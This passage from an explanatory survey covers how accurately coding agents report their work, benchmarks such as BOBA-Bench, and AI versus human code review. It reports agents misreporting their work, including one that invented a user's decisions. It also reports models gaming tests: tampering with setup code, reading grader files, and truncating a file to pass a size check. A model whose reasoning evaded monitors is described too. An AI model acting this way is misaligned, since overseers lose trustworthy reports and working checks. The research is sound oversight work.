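FaithDetector was stricter than the researchers in another case. An agent reported that installing some packages had created a particular file, as the installation command normally does. The researchers accepted this claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed.

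### Limits of the labels and the detector

One author labelled the claims in the random reports and another checked the labels. This is weaker than having two people label the claims separately, because someone who sees an existing label may be inclined to agree with it. For the withdrawn claims, two authors independently classified the kinds of mistakes, and their agreement was fairly good (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

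The same team also designed FaithDetector, so the tool may reflect the team's view of what counts as unfaithful. The baseline's prompt didn't define the word, so part of FaithDetector's lead may come from being built around the team's definition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how much the categories contributed.

They also couldn't recreate the original projects and run the code again, so their labels depend on what the logs contain. If they couldn't tell from the log whether a claim was true or supported, they left the claim unresolved but kept the report in the sample of 435, which could make the 37% figure too low. But the figure also includes unsupported claims that may have been true, and small errors that no one would mind.

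The sessions come from early adopters who work on open-source projects and are willing to publish their logs. Developers at a bank or a hospital may use agents differently. If a developer gave up on a session and committed nothing, the session may be missing. About 69% of the current collection comes from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code, so the results are limited evidence about other agents.

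A language model that checks reports can make the same kinds of mistakes as the one that wrote them. This may matter less here because the detector runs on an OpenAI model, while Anthropic's models wrote most of the reports. The study doesn't show how well Astra would check reports by other copies of Astra. Yang and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents to satisfy an imperfect detector, the agents may learn to write reports that pass instead of accurate ones.

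FaithDetector is also limited to the session record. If the refund agent reported that all refunds now work, the tool could flag that the agent had run only one test. It couldn't detect that the shop has guest customers unless they appeared in the record.

### Overstatement and deception

The 37% figure doesn't mean that agents deceive their users in more than a third of reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, looked for much more serious cases. It used Claude Opus 5 to judge whole sessions and a second model to challenge the most serious verdicts. An overstatement counted as severe only if it had serious consequences or was flagrant, such as an invented test result. Transluce told the judge not to count a false claim as severe if the agent seemed to believe it.

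Transluce found severe overstatement in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from the SWE-chat collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions of its own. The 1.8% and 37% figures differ largely because the two groups counted different things. An agent that miscounts some to-do items has made an unfaithful claim, but not a severe one. The gap between Transluce's two figures suggests that the rate also depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

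The 37% figure is more useful to a team that wants to know how many reports need correction. The 1.8% rate is still worrying for a company that runs thousands of sessions a week, because it amounts to 18 of every 1,000 sessions.

### Whether reports are getting worse

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions, combining an early version of the SWE-chat collection with 14,789 sessions that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. The agent had reported its own work inaccurately in 23% of these episodes. This was the third most common problem, after ignoring an explicit instruction (38%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (27%).

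In one of these episodes, a developer asked an agent to check that a task was complete and that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error, because the database was missing a column.

The share of episodes with an inaccurate self-report rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the total number of episodes per developer message fell. The rising share therefore doesn't show that inaccurate reports became more frequent. If agents' code improves faster than their reports, inaccurate reports will account for a larger share of the remaining complaints.

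Some of the rise may also come from developers running agents from the command line more often later in the period. Inaccurate reports appeared in 27% of command-line episodes, compared with 20% of those in a code editor, and most of the command-line sessions came late in the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share of episodes with inaccurate reports rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

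These figures include only the problems that developers complained about in the conversation. They leave out cases where a developer believed a false report or fixed the code without replying. A language model labelled the episodes, although two people judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and signs of completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

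### Reports that are easier to check

Yang and colleagues propose that a report should state which version of the code each claim is about, under what conditions the agent checked it, where the evidence is and what remains unchecked. In the case of the plugin that hung, the agent could have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a mock client and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. The user would then have known what to test next.

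An agent could also avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing, but that wouldn't help a reviewer either. In another case, an agent reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places on a website but had added only six. A good correction would identify the missing one and keep the claim about the other six. To discourage vague reports, Yang and colleagues suggest testing evaluators on three reports about the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one needlessly cautious. Evaluators should give the work the same score each time and give the accurate report the highest score for reporting. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports or scores would change what developers or agents do.

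### Reasoning text as evidence

In about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports, Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from the log. A natural place to look for the cause is the model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, which many models write before they act or answer. It can contain doubts that the agent leaves out of its report. Some agents that Trinh and colleagues tested wrote in their reasoning that they were stuck, then submitted their work anyway.

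The reasoning isn't always available. The current SWE-chat collection includes it for only about 6,600 of its almost 18,000 sessions.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) usefully distinguishes the plan and report an agent writes from the log of the tool calls it made. Reasoning text belongs with the plan and report because the model writes it too, so it can be wrong in the same way.

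In one of the severe cases in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a user started a workflow in which the agent was supposed to ask about product decisions and save the answers for other agents. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply all 16 times. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had chosen an option. It then saved a file of decisions that the user had never made. An auditor who compared the file with the reasoning would have found them consistent, but the log of the tool's replies showed no answers.

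The reasoning may be no more helpful when an agent is simply overconfident. If the agent in the database example believed that its routine worked, it would probably have said so in its reasoning too.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI and other developers monitor models' reasoning text for signs of misbehaviour, and "monitorability" describes how well this works. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called reasoning text a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight.

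OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection, the monitors missed misbehaviour. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding coded messages in ordinary text.

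OpenAI says these findings come largely from such deliberate tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But if the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on reasoning text, some of the improvement could be due to Astra's text revealing less rather than to better behaviour.

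Monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests, according to a passage from Astra's system card (its technical safety report) quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI's score for how well a model can control its reasoning text rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. If that is right, Astra's reasoning is closer to a second report by the model, because Astra has more control over what goes into it.

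Later models could be even harder to monitor. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen without appearing as text. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method so far that people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

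OpenAI's tests measure whether misbehaviour shows up in the reasoning, but not how often a coding agent's reasoning states the real reason for an ordinary choice, such as rejecting empty payers. An auditor therefore has good reason to follow up a doubt in the reasoning, since the tool calls can often confirm it, but shouldn't take a lack of doubts as a sign that the work is sound.

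## Twenty requests in a row: the BOBA-Bench experiment on outside checks

If nobody checks an agent's overconfident report, the next request builds on whatever the agent left behind. This can happen many times in a row when developers run agents in loops, as some now do. A loop starts an agent on a schedule or after an event such as a failed build, determines when the work is done, and later starts the agent again. In June 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that he no longer prompted the agent himself and instead wrote loops to prompt it.

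In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean designing such loops. They searched 36,710 open-source repositories and found loops in 217, or about 0.6%. The true share may be higher, because a loop that runs on a developer's own machine can leave no trace in the repository.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens to code when an agent works like this. In their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, an agent receives 20 requests for the same project, one after another, with no feedback on whether its work was right.

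### How a chain works

To make a chain, Cuadron and Gupta took a stretch of a real project's history and divided it into 20 changes for which the developers had added tests. A language model wrote a specification for each change from those tests, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies then compared each specification with its tests. The researchers kept a specification only if all three models accepted the same text, and otherwise had it rewritten or dropped it. The benchmark has 280 chains from 140 Python projects, most of them small.

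The agent starts every request in a fresh conversation, with the specification and the code as it stood after the previous request. It can run the program, write tests and take any number of steps. When it submits, a separate grader runs hidden tests for that request and all the earlier ones.

If the agent submits a request as done but the work fails that request's hidden tests, it has made a silent miss. If a test that used to pass now fails, the agent has caused a regression. The agent is not told about either, and it receives the next specification regardless.

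Ten models attempted every chain eight times. A chain counts as complete if the code passes all the hidden tests after request 20, even if the agent broke something earlier and then repaired it.

| Model | Chains complete at the end | Complete with no miss or regression on the way | Chains with a regression | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
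| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |
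| Average | 51.4% | 39.6% | 35.2% | 74.1% |

On average, the agents completed about half of the chains, and fewer than 40% without a miss or regression along the way. The seven models in the middle mostly scored too close together to rank.

### Two success rates for single requests

The paper's two success rates for single requests seem to conflict. According to the abstract, agents complete 95% of requests "taken one at a time", but according to the main results, they complete 66% to 84% of the requests in the chains.

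The lower figures depend on a strict rule. A request in a chain counts as completed only if its own tests pass, it breaks nothing, and no test from an earlier request is still failing. If an agent fails request 5, never repairs it and gets the other 19 right, the grader still counts requests 5 to 20 as incomplete, so the agent has completed only 4 of 20, or 20%.

Cuadron and Gupta don't explain exactly how they calculated the 95%, but it matches their results for requests that didn't build on an earlier failure. The ten models averaged 94.5% when a request started from the developers' own code. In chains that had gone perfectly so far, they failed about 4.5% of requests. The 95% therefore seems to measure how often an agent gets a request right when it starts from sound code, while the 66% to 84% measures how often the whole project is in order afterwards.

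### How small failure rates add up

If an agent has a 4.5% chance of failing each request, its chance of completing all 20 without a failure is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. For ten requests, the chance is 63%. When Cuadron and Gupta did this calculation with each model's own failure rate, the result was within three percentage points of the observed share of clean chains. To finish 90% of 20-request chains cleanly, an agent could fail only about 0.5% of requests, roughly a ninth of the current rate.

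The length of the chains therefore explains most of the drop from 95%. An agent that failed one request in 22 would have just as few clean chains even if its mistakes never made later work harder. Any harm from building on broken code appears only after the first failure, when the chain is no longer clean.

The models also tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 chains and none failed on another 46. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of chains in each group would have been below one. When two models failed on the same chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions were unrelated. A second model is therefore likely to fail where the first one did, though not necessarily in the same way.

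### Who wrote the code and whether it worked

A request could be harder late in a chain because agents write code that is awkward to build on, or because some of that code is wrong. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta had models attempt the same request on two versions of a project. In both versions, all the earlier changes had passed their hidden tests. The developers had written them in one version, and the model had written them in the other, retrying until they passed.

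Success rates on the model's own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, averaging about one point lower. The comparison covers 118 to 131 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, and includes only cases in which the model eventually got every earlier request right. So when agents' code works, they can build on it almost as well as on developers' code, at least in projects they can handle.

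The researchers then left silent mistakes in place and issued the next request, counting only failures on the new request's own tests. Across five models, the average failure rate rose from 9% after a request the model got right to 27% after one it got wrong. Requests that follow a mistake also tend to be harder, so the researchers had three of the models attempt those requests on the developers' code.

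| Share of next requests failed | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Requests that follow a miss, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The same requests, on top of the miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |

The difference between the last two rows is the best estimate of the harm the broken code does. By this estimate, the broken code accounts for all of the increase for Kimi K3, more than half for Astra and about half for Fable 5, although the result for Fable 5 could be due to chance. Agents seldom repaired the damage later. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again, usually within a request or two.

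One regression began with an assumption much like the refund agent's. In cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, request 8 asked for three decorators, labels that change what a function does. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol built this correctly.

Request 9 asked the model to let developers use all three decorators on one function. In its new conversation, the model looked through the project's history and found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit". That commit was its own work on request 8, but the model concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned the decorators. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain.

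A developer who had asked for both features might have caught this at once. The specification for request 9 didn't mention a decorator used alone, and the agent had no memory of request 8. But it wrote down its assumption during the session, so an auditor with the session record could have found it.

### Why agents submit wrong work

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but this did little to prevent failures. After a clean test run, 8.3% of submissions failed their hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. About 59% of the failures followed a clean run. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without one.

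Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 silent misses from an earlier run of the benchmark. In at least 43 of them, the agent had a warning, because its own output named a test that later failed in grading and showed that test still failing the last time it appeared.

A second agent might catch what the first one missed, so the researchers had the ten models judge finished work. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each of these had a correct counterpart by the same model for the same request. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, but didn't know which model had written the code.

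They gave the right verdict 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. They were also more lenient with their own work, accepting 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but 37% to 52% of other models'.

Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, rejecting 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. If those rates held for 1,000 ordinary submissions, of which 86 were wrong, Opus would reject about 20 of the wrong ones and 71 of the correct ones. Fewer than a quarter of its rejections would be justified, and it would accept the other 66 wrong submissions.

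The test was hard because it used only mistakes that an agent had already failed to notice, so the rates may not apply to AI reviewers in production, such as Cloudflare's. Performance also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra did no better than chance here, but it found 87% of unfaithful claims when Yang and colleagues had it compare work reports with session records. A reviewer can look up in the session record whether an agent ran a test, but has to work out whether a program meets its specification.

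### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then added the least informative outside check they could think of. Whenever a request left hidden tests failing, the agent received a message that outside verification had failed, with no mention of which test or why. It then had one chance to repair its work before the next request.

The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 22 points for GLM-5.3 to one point for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request when they got the message, compared with 8% to 30% when they didn't.

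The repairs also broke some code that had worked. The share of chains with a regression rose from an average of 35% to 41%, with increases ranging from 3 to 9 points. The researchers attribute this to starting a new conversation, which forces the agent to relearn how the code works before fixing it. A team that sends work back to an agent should therefore rerun all the old tests as well as the one that failed.

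In a related experiment, requests that followed a successful repair failed no more often than requests on code that had been correct all along. This is encouraging, but the mistakes an agent repairs may be milder than the ones it doesn't.

More than half of the misses remained after one repair attempt, even when the message named the failing tests. With that information, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each repaired about 46% of their misses in one round, compared with about 30% with the bare message. Repeating the bare message for eight rounds raised the figure to between 54% and 59%, a smaller gain per round than naming the tests gave. A developer who reports that a guest refund fails will probably get more fixed per reply than one who says only that the patch is wrong.

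The grader made no errors in these messages, but real users will sometimes complain about software that works. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points, while wrongly rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The agent kept its conversation between repairs in those trials, and a false alarm led it to break a working test in under 2% of cases. That rose to between 3.5% and 11.4% when each repair began in a new conversation.

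Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the hidden tests once costs about a tenth of a cent in computing. The estimate excludes writing the tests, which is the expensive part. The benchmark's tests came from developers who had already built each feature.

### When the check itself is wrong

An agent that misreads a request can build the same mistake into its own tests. The refund agent could write a test that expects a rejection when the payer is missing, and passing it would seem to confirm that turning guests away is right.

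To measure the quality of agents' tests, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a specification alone. Only 30% to 56% of the test suites accepted the developers' correct code. They caught 13% to 84% of wrong implementations, but this range is based on only 7 to 20 projects per model. Poor tests can therefore miss mistakes and also lead an agent to try to fix correct code.

Outside tests can also miss a great deal. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose tests required one compressed file to be smaller than another. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program that cut off the end of the file if it was too big. The official test compared only the files' lengths, so the program passed, although nobody could have decompressed the damaged file.

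Their tool, TestJack, looks for such cases in patches that have already passed. One agent compares a patch with the written task and writes a test for any requirement the patch seems to violate. The tool keeps the test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it, which guards against incorrect tests. Another agent then confirms that the task asked for the behaviour being tested.

Yao and colleagues applied it to 4,487 passing results from five benchmarks and rejected 1,545 of them (34.4%), which reduced the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The rejected results include overlooked cases as well as deliberate tricks, and a language model decided what each task required, so the exact share is debatable. However, every rejection comes with a test that anyone can rerun.

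Two of the five benchmarks belong to the SWE-bench family, which many developers have used to compare coding agents. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported issue from a real project and runs a fixed set of tests on its patch. Ninety-three professional developers screened the tasks for a version called SWE-bench Verified.

Cuadron and Gupta report that OpenAI nevertheless found defects in more than 16% of the Verified tasks. Its audit concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so the true share could be higher. Another OpenAI analysis found defects, including vague and misleading instructions, in about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later version. Careful human screening evidently missed many faults in the tests and instructions.

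BOBA-Bench has faulty checks too. After re-examining suspicious cases, a language model attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. If the same share applied to first failures, the failure rate per request would fall from 4.5% to about 3.8%, and the share of clean chains would rise from 40% to about 46%. The basic result would still hold, but human reviewers have not yet checked the specifications.

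The researchers' own agent also tampered with a check while they were building the benchmark. Some projects didn't run, so the researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol repair the setup files. Each new test had to fail before the developers' change and pass after it. In some repaired projects, the researchers found code that turned a pass into a fail, which made a test seem to meet this condition. They dropped 32 chains because of this and similar manipulation, and moved the grader into a separate container.

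The researchers made another mistake in the false-alarm trials by leaving the schedule of alarms in files the agent could open. GPT-5.6 Sol read at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts, and the researchers had to rerun the trials. Teams should therefore prevent the agent from reading the grader's notes as well as its tests.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Better tests would have caught the truncated file. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that two other problems remain however good the tests are. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions that a check assumes and those in which the software will run. ("Model" here means a description of those conditions, not a language model.)

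Both gaps appeared when an agent had to speed up a program that stores and returns data. Its version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test. The benchmark used predictable values, so the agent's version regenerated them on request without storing anything. The requirements had a gap because they didn't say that the program must keep whatever a client gives it. The predictable test data was a model gap, because real clients send arbitrary values.

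For the refund patch, omitting guests from the ticket leaves a requirement gap, and drawing test data only from registered customers leaves a model gap. A team could fix the data without deciding how guests should get their money back.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish these from an evaluation gap, which exists when the software breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions and the check accepts it anyway. For example, a specification might promise guest refunds, but no test tries one. A team can close this gap, at least in principle, but it can only narrow the other two, because people often don't know what they want until they see the software run, and conditions change. In the paper's example, a company doesn't realise it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out a four-figure sum.

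This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it explains a limit of BOBA-Bench. Its specifications describe only what the developers' tests check, so the benchmark mostly measures whether agents meet written requirements, and an agent that completed every chain could still build something nobody wants.

### What a proof adds

A formal proof can close the evaluation gap because it covers every case the assumptions allow, while a test covers only the cases someone chose. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that combines proofs with a feedback loop. A language model writes a Java program from a list of requirements, and software extracts mathematical models of the program from its code.

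Three tools then check these models. Dafny checks individual functions against conditions that must hold before and after they run. FDR4 checks the behaviour of the whole program, including whether it can get stuck. Isabelle proves that certain conditions stay true as the program changes state. If a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into instructions for the language model, which tries again.

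Wei and colleagues tested it on controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. All 15 runs ended with a program that passed every check. None of the 30 programs that the model wrote in a single attempt passed every check, nor did any program from runs in which the model received only compiler errors. As in BOBA-Bench, agents improved when an outside check showed that they were wrong, and here the feedback also identified what to fix.

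The programs had only about 220 to 620 lines and used a restricted form of Java. The proofs also apply to the extracted models, so the real program could still be wrong if the extraction is faulty. CompCert, the verified C compiler, had a similar weakness where its description of the processor was incomplete.

The proofs also depend on the requirements, which the researchers wrote themselves. There are 23 for the ground robot and 81 for the chemical detector. As with the wrong limit in the elevator diagram, a mistake in a requirement carries through to the program. If a requirement tells the ground robot to start turning too close to an obstacle, FORGE can prove that the program follows the requirement, but the robot will still hit the obstacle.

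According to the researchers, one advantage is that developers never have to read the formal models. This lets far more people use proofs, but someone still has to confirm that the proved statements match the requirements. FORGE helps by recording which code and which proof belong to each requirement, so a reviewer can start from the plain-language requirement.

### A checker for an unattended loop

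In the advice on loops that Lulla and colleagues collected, practitioners stress separating the agent that does the work from whatever checks it. Several sources recommend letting a loop only report at first, then act unattended once its checker has proved reliable. The BOBA-Bench results support this caution if the checker is another language model. A team could test the checker beforehand by giving it a mix of correct work and known mistakes, then counting the mistakes it accepts and the correct work it rejects.

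Practitioners also warn of "verifier theater", in which a checker approves work without really checking it, and of loops that try to fix something indefinitely. One build-repair loop reportedly used about eight million tokens (the units of text that model companies bill by) in 48 hours. A tighter loop would stop after a few failed repairs and refer the problem to a person, since most of the benefit in the trials with repeated messages came in the first four rounds.

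Claims about how much loops achieve still rest on anecdotes and companies' own figures. Lulla and colleagues found no systematic evidence of the benefits. They have designed a controlled experiment but have not yet run it.

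## Cloudflare's AI reviewers and the dispute over human code review

An unattended loop needs a checker, and some companies already use language models for this. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, has AI agents that review its engineers' code before it merges and can block a change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains that engineers often used to wait hours for a colleague's first review. The company first tried several existing AI review tools but found them too inflexible. It then gave a model the diff and asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist and recommended error handling that the code already had.

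### From merge request to verdict

When an engineer opens a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), the system filters out files that a reviewer doesn't need, such as automatically generated lists of package versions. It then normally assigns two agents, a coordinator and a general reviewer, to a change of up to ten lines, and four agents to a change of up to 100 lines. Larger changes, and any that touch security-related files, get the full set of seven or more.

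Each specialist covers one subject, such as security, performance, documentation or the company's engineering rules. It can open other files and search the codebase. Its instructions list what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, should report missing validation of untrusted input but ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found the lists of what to ignore especially valuable, because developers soon stop reading a tool's warnings if too many are doubtful.

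The specialists grade each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator, which usually runs on a more capable model, merges duplicates and drops findings that look speculative or wrong, reading the source code if it isn't sure. It then applies these rules:

| What remains | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approves |
| Some warnings, but no risk to the running service | Approves with comments |
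| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
| A critical finding, or a risk to the running service | Blocks the merge |

A human reviewer can override the AI review by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the agents found. Cloudflare added this for urgent fixes and model provider outages, and the system records each use. Engineers can also contest a single finding by replying to it. If the reply is "won't fix", the next review treats the finding as resolved. If it is "I disagree", the coordinator reads the engineer's reason and either accepts it or argues back.

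The refund patch would probably get the lightest review, because it adds only a few lines. Even the full set of agents might not object, because the patch adds input validation, which the security reviewer is instructed to look for.

### A month of Cloudflare's own figures

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's AI review system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. The agents reported 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. Engineers used the "break glass" override 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests.

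The low override rate, which Cloudflare presents as a success, is weak evidence that the reviews were right. The system approves most changes that have only minor problems, so engineers often had nothing to override, and the 288 cases exclude findings that engineers dismissed with "won't fix". Cloudflare says the system finds real bugs with "impressive accuracy" but doesn't publish the share of findings that were correct or the number of bugs it missed. It also says the security reviewer has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but its own table shows a proportion of almost 9% for the code quality reviewer (6,460 of 74,898).

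Cloudflare doesn't yet consider its AI review system a replacement for human review. It says AI reviewers often don't know why engineers designed a system the way they did, can't confirm that a change is safe for every system that depends on the changed code, and miss subtle bugs that depend on timing.

### Monperrus's case against mandatory human review

Martin Monperrus, one of the researchers behind Repairnator, thinks companies should go further. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, for two reasons.

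The first argument against human review is that it gives no real assurance. An agent can write hundreds of plausible, consistent lines containing a subtle error that a person reading the diff is likely to miss. Close reading takes so much effort that reviewers approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. The second argument is that reviewers can't keep up. Agents produce many more changes, but reviewers have no more hours than before. As the queue grows, reviewers hurry, and the review becomes a formality that still delays the work.

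Monperrus also argues that as agents catch more bugs, a human review has fewer left to find but takes just as long. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on reviews.

Under the proposed replacement, an independent agent reviews each change, and people step in when the agent is unsure or the change crosses a set risk threshold. Monperrus reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. The paper's conclusion adds to this list changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen.

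That last exception could cover much ordinary work. The refund patch falls under it, because the fact that some customers are guests may not be written down anywhere the agent can look. But an agent that doesn't know about guests has no reason to call for a person. The proposal depends on agents noticing that a requirement is missing, and the models Trinh and colleagues tested usually failed to do so.

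The paper collects existing evidence and reports no new experiment. It describes agent reviews as deterministic, although a language model can report different problems when it reviews the same code twice.

### What review does besides finding bugs

People who defend human review can accept much of Monperrus's evidence. Monperrus cites a study of reviews at Microsoft in which most comments dealt with style, suggested small improvements or asked about intent. Another paper from Microsoft concluded that reviews mainly spread knowledge and make code easier to maintain. If so, an agent that matches a person at finding bugs still does only part of a reviewer's job.

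A colleague who reviews the refund patch learns how refunds work and can fix them when the author is away. Monperrus replies that agents can explain any change on demand, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that teams would lose. Such explanations help a developer who knows what to ask, but review shows the change to someone who wouldn't otherwise have looked at it.

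A reviewer can also question whether a change should be made at all. For the refund patch, a reviewer could ask why the service should reject a refund without a payer, even if the code has no visible fault. An agent could ask this too, but someone who knows the business would still have to answer.

Finally, human review leaves a person who can answer for the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. They wanted credible evidence that someone had validated the change, and a person clearly accountable for it. These are self-reports, and reviewers may act differently when many changes are waiting.

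This last argument depends on how carefully engineers review the code. An engineer who approves 40 changes a day without reading them can be blamed for a fault but can't explain it, which is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone. Defenders of human review therefore need to show that reviewers have the time to understand what they approve.

### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied code review at a software company that pushed its engineers to use AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

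The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, developers' output rose 46% after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

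More developers at the company were also opening pull requests, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
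| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the table and the growth in volume cover the same periods, people commented on more pull requests than before, even though the percentage fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end, and people commented on about 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

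This supports Monperrus on speed, but the evidence on assurance is less clear. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. That could be rubber-stamping, but a reviewer can also read a good change carefully and have nothing to add. Reviewers were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment before the push to use AI.

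Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The labelled changes may tend to be harder, so the difference isn't necessarily due to AI.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The missing human reviews may not have been catching much, or these measures may miss most of what goes wrong. If a patch made the refund service turn guests away, it might be months before anyone undid it. The researchers claim only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and they warn that their measures leave out incidents, undiscovered defects and how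 hard the code is to maintain.

### Agent-written pull requests in open source

Human review of agents' code is even more limited in many public projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review. Agents did most of the reviews that took place, and people who took part often gave an agent instructions instead of judging the code themselves.

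*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI also received no explicit review before they were closed. Projects approved such pull requests faster and scrutinized them less when they came from developers who owned little of the code than when they came from core members. That is worrying, because developers who own little of the code are less likely to know what a change might break.

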